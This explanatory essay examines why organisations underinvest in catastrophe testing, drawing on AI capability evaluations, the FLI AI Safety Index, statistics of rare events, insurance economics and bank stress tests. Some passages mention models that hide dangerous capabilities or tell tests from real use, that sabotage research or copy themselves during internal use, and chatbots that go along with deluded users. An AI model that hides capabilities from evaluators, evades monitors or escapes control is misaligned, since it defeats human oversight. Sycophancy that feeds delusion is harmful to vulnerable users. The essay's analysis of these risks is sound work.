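# Why organisations underinvest in testing for rare catastrophes

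## What catastrophe testing is and why it brings so little feedback

A catastrophic risk is a small or unknown chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths or damage beyond what the responsible firm could pay for. Catastrophe testing is any test aimed at these rare, extreme outcomes. A bank does it when it calculates what it would lose in a severe recession, an oil company when it checks that the equipment on the seabed could seal a runaway well, and the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model when it checks whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The same organisations also test for ordinary faults, which customers notice and complain about, and both kinds of testing draw on the same budget, staff and few weeks before a launch. Critics of banks, space agencies, drillers and AI companies argue that testing for rare disasters gets too small a share of these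 resources. They may well be right, but this is hard to show because organisations get so little feedback on whether their catastrophe tests were worth the money.

### One model, two kinds of test

Product red teaming means attacking one's own AI product before release to find failures that ordinary users, customers or the press would encounter. The "red" comes from a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there through Cold War simulations and computer security to AI developers, few of whom had heard of it before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The paper also criticises AI red teams for now looking mostly for flaws in the model itself and neglecting how it interacts with users, other software and institutions.

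A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something catastrophic, or help someone do it, in areas such as biology, cyberattacks or autonomous action. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A low score may mean that the model is harmless or that the testers did not try hard enough.

Companies that run these evaluations usually tie them to a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the steps it will take if it finds them. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, though the testing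 behind the frameworks varies enormously. OpenAI, for example, rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. When the company released ChatGPT agent, it activated the safeguards for a High rating even though it had no definitive evidence that the model met this threshold.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 went through both kinds of test before its release in September 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) reports both sets of results. The ordinary tests covered how the model handled requests that broke the company's usage policy, conversations with users in distress, and political questions. It rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave safe answers to harmful ones slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly when they were about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it had also become worse at handling requests about tracking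 and surveillance. Any of these failures would hurt a user, or someone a user wanted to track. When a product is popular, such failures turn up soon after launch, and some of the people affected complain or journalists report the problem.

The catastrophe tests cover different questions about the same model. In chemistry and biology, Anthropic distinguishes between a capability relating to the synthesis of known weapons (CB-1) and one relating to novel weapons (CB-2). It treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model's weaknesses limited how far it could replace scarce human experts. It found no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities in cyberattack, and no sustained doubling of the company's own pace of development that it could attribute to AI. The people with most at stake in the biological verdict are mostly not customers and will never hear of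 the test. If the verdict is wrong, it may take years for anyone to find out, and perhaps nobody will, because an attack also requires a person with the intent, a laboratory and patience.

Two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, show how quickly a developer can find and fix ordinary problems. In this line of models, the two names refer to one underlying model with stricter and looser safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's tests found that the pair handled discussions of suicide and self-harm worse in some respects than earlier models, and the company largely dealt with the problem by rewriting its chatbot's standing instructions. After release, Fable 5's biology safeguards were catching everyday questions about lab results and symptoms and switching users to a less capable model each time. In August 2026 the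 company changed the safeguards and cut these switches by about 85% in its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained barred, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

When a safeguard wrongly sends a user's question about a blood test to a weaker model, the user can notice within seconds. If it wrongly lets through a question from someone planning an attack, nobody complains, because the only person who knows about the mistake has every reason to keep quiet.

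### What a clean record can establish

If an organisation has done something hazardous n times without a failure, and the true failure rate is p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would have made the record less than 5% likely, so the highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

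The bound is looser than most people expect. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. The old agent's known rate was 0.15%, so the results from these 167 patients cannot rule out that the new agent is twelve times as dangerous as the old one.

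The same calculation works with years in place of patients. Bounding a yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. A company that has gone 30 years without one can bound its yearly risk only at about 1 in 10. The approximation breaks down for very small n, but the exact formula gives a bound of 53% a year after four years without a catastrophe, which is roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared. The record alone therefore does almost nothing to rule out a 53% yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, although nobody thinks the risk has been that high. The calculation also assumes that every year carries the same risk, which is plainly false of a technology whose makers replace it every few months. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) attributes the absence of any society-scale disaster so far mostly to models not yet being capable enough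 to put the companies' tests under real strain.

Winkler and colleagues think people rely too much on the upper bound, which is not a best guess. They prefer to start from a prior, which states which rates seemed plausible before the data came in. If doctors expected the new agent to resemble the old one, and were 95% sure its rate was below 0.75%, then 167 patients without an event bring the expected rate down to 0.022% and the upper bound to 0.11%. That bound is far more reassuring than 1.8%, and more sensible, but it depends on knowledge of the old agent. When the statisticians tried several standard priors meant to express no knowledge, the upper bound ranged from nearly zero to 1.8% on the same data. With no events to count, the estimate depends largely on the prior, so two careful people can look at the same clean record and disagree by a factor of a thousand for the rest of their lives.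 An AI-assisted pandemic has no older version with a known rate to inform the prior.

An individual manager gets even less feedback. If an organisation has a 1-in-100 chance of a disaster each year, a manager who holds a post for three years has a 97% chance (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99) of never seeing one. The manager would need to stay for 69 years to have an even chance of seeing one.

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a testing programme costing $2 million a year would halve that chance. The programme would avert $5 million of expected loss a year. If a hundred managers each cancelled such a programme and left after three years, about 97 would have had no disaster and would have saved $6 million each. If they had all kept it, 98 or 99 would have had no disaster. A board could not tell from these results which decision was better, and if it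 looked at costs, it would promote the managers who cancelled. Years without a disaster also make one seem less likely than it is, a tendency that economists call disaster myopia. Near misses, events that could have become disasters but did not, supply some of the missing information if someone studies them.

An organisation may also be unable to learn from the failure itself. A company whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice can fix the fault and add the case to its next round of tests. A company destroyed by a single failure cannot use the lesson, although its competitors and regulators can. If the failure kills everyone, nobody can use it. Häggström's example is the first nuclear detonation, in July 1945, which physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them looked into the question and judged ignition very unlikely, yet they ended their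 report, dated 1946, by calling further work "highly desirable". The detonation had gone ahead anyway. Ignition was in fact impossible, but the people in charge did not know that, and if they had been wrong, nobody would have been left to run a second test with better procedures.

Surviving a risk once is also little evidence that one would survive it repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for AI development. Häggström points out that if developers accepted such a risk for each new model, the risks would accumulate, and extinction would be more likely than not by the thirty-fifth release. Anyone still alive before then would have seen only releases that did not cause extinction.

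### Learning the odds by experience

Psychologists have produced a small version of this problem in the laboratory. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues showed 100 students at the Technion in Haifa three pairs of gambles each, from a set of six, and asked them to choose one gamble from each pair. Half the students read the outcomes and their probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked, for free, before choosing one gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point.

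One pair closely resembles the decision whether to pay for catastrophe testing. The students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is a slightly larger loss on average. Of those who had read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had learned by clicking. In another pair, they could take 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4, so the rare event was getting nothing. Here 36% of readers took the gamble, compared with 88% of clickers. Across the six pairs, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, predicts that people will choose as if they give rare events too much weight. Those who read the odds did so, but those who clicked chose as if they gave rare events too little weight.

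The main reason is that the students drew too few times to see rare events reliably. The median student clicked 15 times per problem, about seven times on each button, and in seven draws a 10% event fails to appear almost half the time. Of the students who had to decide about the 32-point loss, 12 had seen it less often than its true rate, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who had seen it at least that often, 6 took it. Students also gave more weight to recent draws than to early ones, and the recent draws seldom included a rare event.

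Fox and Hadar (2006) argue in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory* that very little of this is psychology. They obtained the original data and reanalysed each choice using the frequencies the student had actually seen. Most choices then fitted prospect theory, at about the same rate as the choices of students who had read the odds. In their own replication with 46 students, people's probability estimates matched the frequencies they had seen almost perfectly. On this account, the students who clicked had no special tendency to overlook rare events, and many of them had never seen one.

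Later studies found a smaller gap. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points, well below the original 36. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and close to zero when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, though some gap remained when the experimenters almost eliminated sampling error. *Sample decisions with description and experience* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2022) argues that part of the remaining gap is reasonable. Someone who has seen one success in five tries knows less than someone who has read that the chance is 20%, and ought to choose differently. In the paper's experiments, people who worked from samples responded to the strength of the evidence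 and more often picked the option with the higher expected payoff.

If anything, these corrections make the finding more worrying for organisations. Training might fix a bias, but a manager who has not seen a disaster because it has not happened yet is reasoning correctly from too little data. Telling people the odds helps in the laboratory, but no one can tell a manager the odds of a catastrophe. The nearest substitute is a test, which gives the people in charge some information about a danger they have not met. However, the experiments had students playing for cents and counted events with probabilities of up to 20% as "rare", so the results may not carry over to a company facing a 1-in-1,000 disaster.

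The laboratory account also does not easily explain the behaviour of AI company leaders, who have read descriptions of the danger and written some of them. Häggström notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of AI going catastrophically wrong at between 10% and 25%, and that Amodei and his counterparts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023. These leaders know about the danger, and Häggström attributes their behaviour to short-term market incentives, confidence that they can handle the problem, and the belief that someone else would build the technology anyway.

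After a disaster, experience can mislead in the opposite direction. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer on the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they overestimated the chance of another attack, and more people died as a result. Similarly, an organisation that has just had a catastrophe may overspend on preventing a repeat.

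### How much testing would be enough

An organisation underinvests in testing when it skips tests that would avert more expected harm than they cost society. If a further test costs c and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and the catastrophe would do harm H, the test is worth running when c is less than Δp × H. (This puts a monetary value on lives, which not everyone accepts.) A company can therefore spend less on catastrophe tests than on product red teaming and still spend enough, so comparing the two budgets alone doesn't show whether it underinvests.

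The H in the formula includes harm to people outside the firm, and a firm that considers only its own finances will leave most of that out. Kolt (2023), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, argues that organisations building AI systems do not bear the costs of harms spread across society and so have little incentive to install adequate safeguards. The incentive is weaker still because a firm cannot pay damages beyond its assets. A level of testing that is prudent for the company can therefore be too low for society.

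Finding the right level of spending requires a value for Δp, which is hard to estimate with so little feedback. Suppose a $10 million yearly testing programme would cut the probability of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm by a tenth. If the yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, the programme averts $100 million of expected harm a year and is probably worth enlarging. If the probability is 1 in a million, it averts $100,000 and wastes nearly all its budget. The break-even probability is 1 in 10,000, and by the rule of three, it would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the true probability is lower. The one-tenth cut is also a guess, since it depends on whether the tests detect the danger and whether anybody acts on the results.

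A sceptic can reasonably object that if nobody knows the probability, a large enough harm will justify any budget, and the money will go to whoever describes the worst disaster. Häggström is not a sceptic, but he recognises the difficulty. He gives serious weight to the calculation that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers have never agreed on how to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. If the calculation includes everyone who might live in the distant future, then on some estimates even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ yields trillions of expected deaths, and everyday acts such as crossing the street become impossible to justify. Testing money could also go towards problems that affect people using the product now, such as the weaknesses Anthropic found in conversations about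 suicide. Bengio and colleagues describe the policy version of the problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

The strength of the sceptic's case depends on the risk. It is weak for cyberattack, where developers have measured the capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them against a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction. The argument for testing that capability doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge harm. The sceptic's case is stronger for the risk that an AI system takes control away from people altogether. Häggström puts that risk in double-digit percentages and acknowledges that others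 dispute the estimate.

More money for testing might also achieve less than its advocates hope. Häggström considers current AI testing close to useless against truly powerful models, because testers can try only a finite number of situations, users keep discovering new abilities months after release, and a model clever enough to be dangerous may also be able to hide the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. Häggström concludes that companies should stop building such powerful models. A sceptic would agree that more testing may achieve little, but would conclude that companies should spend the money elsewhere.

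Neither conclusion rules out the cheap early tests, because an unknown probability may not be low. In the example above, a test that could show whether the risk is above or below 1 in 10,000 would help the company decide whether to spend $10 million a year or nothing. That information is valuable even if the test prevents no harm directly. Its value falls with each repetition, so the sceptic has a better argument against a company's tenth evaluation of the same danger than against its first.

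## What nine AI companies test for and what they leave out

Some AI companies publish long reports on their catastrophe tests, and others publish nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, compares nine of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI in the United States, Google DeepMind in Britain, Mistral in France, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts on AI and its governance each gave the companies letter grades in the domains the expert knew best, and the institute averaged the results.

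Risk assessment is the domain closest to catastrophe testing. Its six indicators cover dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, human uplift trials, independent review, outside testing before release, and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who find flaws). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai got an F. On the reviewers' scale, a C means partial assessments with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment.

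These grades are based mostly on documents that the companies chose to publish and the institute could not verify. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the institute's survey. An F therefore means that a company showed the reviewers nothing convincing, though it may have run tests in private. Each reviewer also decided how much weight to give each indicator, so a small difference between two grades means little.

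The Future of Life Institute also campaigns. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and one indicator in its index records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. That indicator belongs to a different domain and does not affect the risk-assessment grades. Still, the panel includes David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and such a panel is probably more inclined than most to conclude that companies test too little. The appendix is more useful than the grades because it lists what each company published and where, so a reader who distrusts the panel can check the sources.

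### Who tests what

The table shows the tests that each company had published for its flagship model by 3 June 2026.

| Company and model | Grade | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack | Automating AI research | Deception and scheming | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
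| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | D- | Yes | Yes | No | One benchmark | One benchmark |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | F | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | F | No | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 | F | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | F | No | No | No | No | No |

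Anthropic asked nine biologists and two chemists to seek help with catastrophic weapons from Claude Opus 4.7, a predecessor of the Opus 5.5 model described above, and to score how much help it gave. The company also set the model long virology tasks and tested whether it could design DNA orders that would evade sellers' screening. The model solved 96% of a standard set of capture-the-flag puzzles, which test cyberattack skills by having the solver break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Puzzles that a model nearly always solves can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous, so Anthropic also measured how often Opus 4.7 could turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. To check for manipulation, the company had the model plan simulated campaigns to suppress votes and polarise a country.

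OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with 350 unpublished questions on virology experiments that had gone wrong, and with questions on 52 laboratory protocols that 12 scientists with doctorates had also answered. Its cyber tests included 15 simulated computer networks and an open-ended search for flaws in well-defended, widely used software. For the risk that a model might speed up AI research itself, OpenAI used 41 real bugs from its own experiments and 20 problems that had each held up senior staff for at least a day. It rated the model High in biology and cyberattack, and below High in self-improvement.

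At Google DeepMind, experts designed attack scenarios in biology and compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's help with what an attacker could find on the web. In tests of cyberattack capability, the model reached the company's "alert threshold", which is set below the level at which the company considers the capability critical. In an experiment on manipulation, the model changed human participants' beliefs more effectively than material that did not come from an AI. Google DeepMind told the institute in its survey response that it had made "very minor" changes to the model after the final safety tests, and that the summary published with the model did not mention them.

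Based on its tests, Meta treated Muse Spark as high-risk in biology and chemistry before safeguards and as "moderate or lower" after them. It also tested whether the model could find and exploit software flaws, sabotage AI research or copy itself to other machines.

xAI ran mostly standard benchmarks on Grok 4.1 and compared the scores with those of other models. It assigned the model no risk level, so a reader cannot tell what score would have stopped the release. Grok 4.1 scored higher than its predecessor for both deception and manipulation.

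The other four companies had published no dangerous-capability evaluations of these models. Z.ai did report that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find security flaws in real software. Z.ai presented the score as evidence of GLM-5's capability, whereas Anthropic used the same benchmark to judge how dangerous its own model was.

OpenAI and Meta both treated their models as potentially dangerous in biology and relied on safeguards to contain the danger. This weakens an otherwise reasonable argument for companies that trail them, which is that a weaker model hardly needs its own tests if stronger ones have passed. A rival some months behind will reach the same level of capability without having shown that it has comparable safeguards. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai also let anyone download model weights, after which the developer can neither withdraw the model nor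 stop users from removing its safeguards.

### What changed in a year

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covered seven companies and found that three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities. Meta has since joined them. The institute has also added Alibaba Cloud and Mistral to the index, but neither had published such tests for its flagship model. The share of companies reporting substantive testing has therefore barely changed, from 43% (three of seven) to 44% (four of nine).

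Some companies improved and then slipped back. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* credited xAI and Z.ai with disclosing more about their risk assessments, and praised Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. In 2026, Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5, and xAI did not return the institute's survey.

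Anthropic's grade also rose from C+ to B and then fell back to C+, while DeepSeek's rose from F to D and fell back to F. The review panel had six members in the first of these editions, eight in the second and seven in the third, so changes in the panel may explain some of the movement.

### Do the results support the conclusions?

A long list of tests is worth little if the results do not bear on the decision to release a model. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety claims, argued in 2025 that the results companies published did not support their conclusions that the models were safe. A developer might call a model safe even though it did well on a difficult biology test, without explaining how the score was consistent with that conclusion. That July, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers similarly wrote that the reasoning that should link a test to a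 risk was "usually absent".

The leading companies have since come to rely less on the claim that a model is incapable of harm. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 could help with known biological and chemical weapons, and it applied protections anyway. Meta said it could not rule out that its model would contribute substantially to its threat scenarios. When a test cannot show that a model is safe, it is sensible to assume that it is dangerous, and doing so answers much of Stein-Perlman's criticism. It also means that preventing harm now depends heavily on the safeguards.

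Companies still need to show that their models lack the capabilities for the worst outcomes, such as novel weapons. They now give more of their reasoning, which is progress because outsiders can challenge it. According to the Future of Life Institute's appendix, OpenAI placed GPT-5.5 below its top cyber level because the model could not, on its own, build a complete working attack on well-defended real targets. Anthropic's experts found Opus 4.7 good at combining published work but weak at anything that needed a new approach, and overconfident about whether a synthesis would work.

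The reasoning is thinner for automated AI research. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed its threshold partly because its models' capabilities had not been improving at twice the earlier pace, and partly because a senior official judged that the model could not yet replace the company's researchers. Nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce that judgement, though it may well be right. The 2026 reviewers complained that companies rarely set numerical thresholds in advance. Without one, a company can decide after seeing a worrying score that it was not worrying enough. It is also less clear than before what companies would do about a bad result, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their earlier pledges to pause.

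### What the leading companies leave out

None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the Future of Life Institute assessed. In such a trial, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without the model, for example using only the internet. The comparison shows whether the model lets people do something they otherwise could not. A written test cannot show this, because laboratory work depends on practical know-how that people rarely write down. Google DeepMind's study of manipulation did use human participants, but it measured the model's effect on the people talking to it, not how much the model could help an attacker.

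Companies have run uplift trials on other models. Anthropic was the only company with human trials in biology in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index. Its next round of testing had none, according to the December edition. Anthropic then ran two for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which specialists with doctorates tried to work out, step by step, how to reconstruct a difficult virus. It ran none for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial in any system card since GPT-5's. Panoplia Laboratories ran a trial in a real laboratory, where novices worked either with AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone.

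Companies have some reason not to repeat these trials with every model. The trials take far longer than an automated benchmark, and a trial on one model gives some evidence about closely related models. But if novices gained little from Gemini 2.5 Pro, that does not show that they would gain little from a stronger model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Independent review of the companies' own tests is also missing. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of it at any of the nine companies. An independent reviewer would check that staff ran the tests properly and say whether the conclusions followed. Outsiders test some of the models, but they run their own experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 4.7 for cyberattack and misalignment. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-5.5 included that institute, its American counterpart and specialist groups such as SecureBio,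 which works on biological risks, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming. Google DeepMind and Meta also used several outside groups.

The outside testers are not fully independent either. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline. They need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing, and it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind pays its testers and publishes its own summary of what they found. Both companies say that payment never depends on the result. In one case where OpenAI asked for redactions, the evaluator METR published its findings and said that it had not changed its conclusions. The arrangement can evidently produce honest work, but the company still chooses who tests the model and, in large part, what the public reads about it.

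The third gap concerns the time before release, when a company's own staff are already using the model. During that time, a model that writes code inside the company could sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use had begun. According to the institute's summary, only OpenAI disclosed this timing, but Meta also did so in a survey answer included in the appendix, saying that outside tests of Muse Spark came before broad internal use. The appendix gives no timing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

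In its survey answer, OpenAI acknowledged that strong cyber skills could remove an obstacle for a model inclined to escape or to sabotage research. It also described a monitoring system that reads the work of its internal coding agents and raises alerts. Such monitoring may detect a model attempting either, but it does not show beforehand whether broad internal use is a good idea.

### Why product testing pays better

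*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers an economic explanation for the neglect of catastrophic risks. It distinguishes product accidents, which hurt a company's customers, from accidents that hurt third parties. Buyers will pay less for a product they know may harm them. If the expected harm is $10 per buyer, a company that cuts it to $5 can charge up to $5 more, so safety is part of the product's quality. When buyers can't judge safety, a company's reputation can partly substitute for that knowledge.

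Trout's example from AI is hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to state falsehoods confidently. It annoys customers and keeps banks and other cautious buyers away. A company that solved it would win business, so AI companies have a reason to work on it even if no regulator tells them to.

The victims of an engineered virus would mostly not be the developer's customers, so market pressure gives the developer little reason to prevent this kind of harm. Trout argues that legal liability matters more here than it does for harm to customers. That leaves liability as the main incentive, and it works badly for rare catastrophes. Nobody can sue over a pandemic that has not happened. If one did happen, the victims would have to trace it to a particular model, and even then the developer's assets would limit how much they could recover.

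The earlier condition for a worthwhile test, c < Δp × H, describes what is good for society. A company that looks only at its profits will run the test when c < s × Δp × H, where s is the share of the harm that comes back to it through lost sales, damaged reputation and court awards. Take two tests that each cost $1 million and avert $10 million of expected harm. If 40% of the harm to customers comes back to the company, the test that protects them is worth $4 million to it. If 5% of the harm to third parties comes back, the other test is worth $500,000, and the company will skip it although the two are equally valuable to society. (The percentages are invented.)

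Competition makes this worse, in Trout's view. Companies gain a reliable advantage over their rivals by spending on capability, but not by spending on rare and uncertain risks. Safety research also has high upfront costs, and competitors can use the results without paying for them. The same is true of tests, since a company that works out how to measure a danger has in effect done so for the whole industry. One remedy is to share the costs, as when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and helped to fund the Panoplia trial.

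Catastrophes can hurt customers as well as third parties. Trout gives the example of a coding agent that puts a bug into a client's core platform and causes widespread shutdowns. Because this harms a customer, the market gives the developer some incentive to prevent it. Neglect should be worst for harms that are both rare and borne by third parties.

Trout's direct evidence of neglect is suggestive at best. He cites press reports that leading companies rushed dangerous-capability evaluations or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling superhuman AI. He also cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted more priority for AI safety research. When the examples of such research included biased AI, fewer said "much more", which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected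 part. He reads a lot into one change of wording, and the question was about research in general, not testing.

Trout also has an interest in the answer. He is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) recommends requiring AI developers to insure themselves against catastrophes. According to a note in the article, he completed the research before he joined the insurer, and the insurer did not fund it. The basic argument about buyers and bystanders is in any case standard economics that others developed long before anyone sold AI insurance.

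Comparing what companies spend on each kind of testing would be the most direct check, but reliable figures are scarce. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked on safety research. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI named teams or research areas without giving numbers. Z.ai gave a figure of "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting round the chatbot's restrictions. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024, but the estimate does not separate out safety spending.

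Bug bounties are a small exception, since companies publish what they pay. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single method that would make GPT-5.5 answer all five of the company's test questions on biological risks. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a comparable find. xAI pays up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws, such as a leak of user data, but its programme excludes model behaviour. Only xAI's rules match what Trout's account would predict.

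### Are everyday harms the neglected ones?

Many people allege in court that AI companies have failed to control harms to their own users, which market pressure would be expected to prevent. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) reports that seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that their chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. In another case, the family of Adam Raine alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. The companies may yet defeat some of these claims. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish extensively on biological weapons, although as far as anyone knows, their models have not helped anybody use one.

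One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the companies' definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow" and complained that they did not discuss how they chose which risks to test. The reviewer also called their focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". On this view, the leading companies prepare too much for imagined disasters and too little for the harm people already suffer.

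The institute's grades give this objection some support. Its index grades companies separately on current harms and risk assessment. Anthropic, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai did better on current harms, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did better on risk assessment, and Mistral failed both. If companies consistently put everyday harms first, most should have done better on current harms, but only four of the nine did. The comparison is rough, because the current-harms domain also covers matters such as military contracts, and because the institute grades it on outcomes but grades risk assessment on effort.

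This is partly compatible with Trout's argument. Markets protect customers from harms that they notice and dislike, such as a wrong answer about a train time. But a chatbot that agrees too readily with a lonely and deluded user may be dangerous precisely because the user likes it, and so renews the subscription. Another of the institute's reviewers observed that psychosis and suicide are cases where the training arguably works "too well", because the model goes along with whatever the user wants. Trout himself reports the finding that makers take less care when buyers are less able to see how safe a product is. Being a customer therefore gives some protection, but much less than the simple version of the theory implies.

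Still, these harms produce the feedback that catastrophe tests lack. The families can show a court the conversations, and their lawsuits give developers a reason to change the product, though too late to prevent the harm to those families.

The long catastrophe reports are harder for Trout to explain. All nine companies compete in much the same market, so shared incentives cannot explain why Anthropic tests for five kinds of danger and Mistral for none. Their leaders' beliefs probably explain much of the difference. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have warned publicly about extinction, whereas Mistral's leaders have consistently downplayed such risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Reputation may matter too. One reviewer suspected companies of "safety-washing", or selling their products as safer than rivals' when the difference in the largest risks is marginal.

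Incentives better explain which tests are skipped by companies whose leaders sincerely fear a catastrophe. Many of the tests that the leading companies run are cheap to repeat, and some measure skills that customers will pay for, such as finding flaws in code or debugging an experiment. Uplift trials, independent reviews and outside tests before internal use are the easiest to put off. An uplift trial is slow and doesn't help sell the model, an independent reviewer might publicly disagree with the company, and outside tests before internal use would delay the company's own engineers from using a valuable tool.

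## Banks before 2008 and the severe stress tests they did not run

Before the 2008 financial crisis, large banks regularly ran stress tests but left out the ones most likely to bring bad news. A stress test calculates what a bank would lose in a specified severe scenario, such as a deep recession. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which brings together supervisors from many countries, reported in *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) that scenarios banks labelled "severe" typically produced estimated losses of no more than a quarter's earnings. It also found that most banks had tested scenarios far milder than the crisis that followed.

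In February 2009, Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gave a speech called *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* at a conference of people who worked on stress tests. The speech attributes the failure to disaster myopia, risks that spread from bank to bank, and incentives that gave staff no reason to look at severe scenarios. It also describes the mathematical tools that had made people feel safe.

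### Value at risk and the calm decade

The main tool was value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should have only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. Banks took it up after the stock market crash of October 1987. By 1989 the chairman of JP Morgan wanted a daily report on how much the bank could lose if the next day turned out relatively bad, and VaR became the standard way to calculate that figure.

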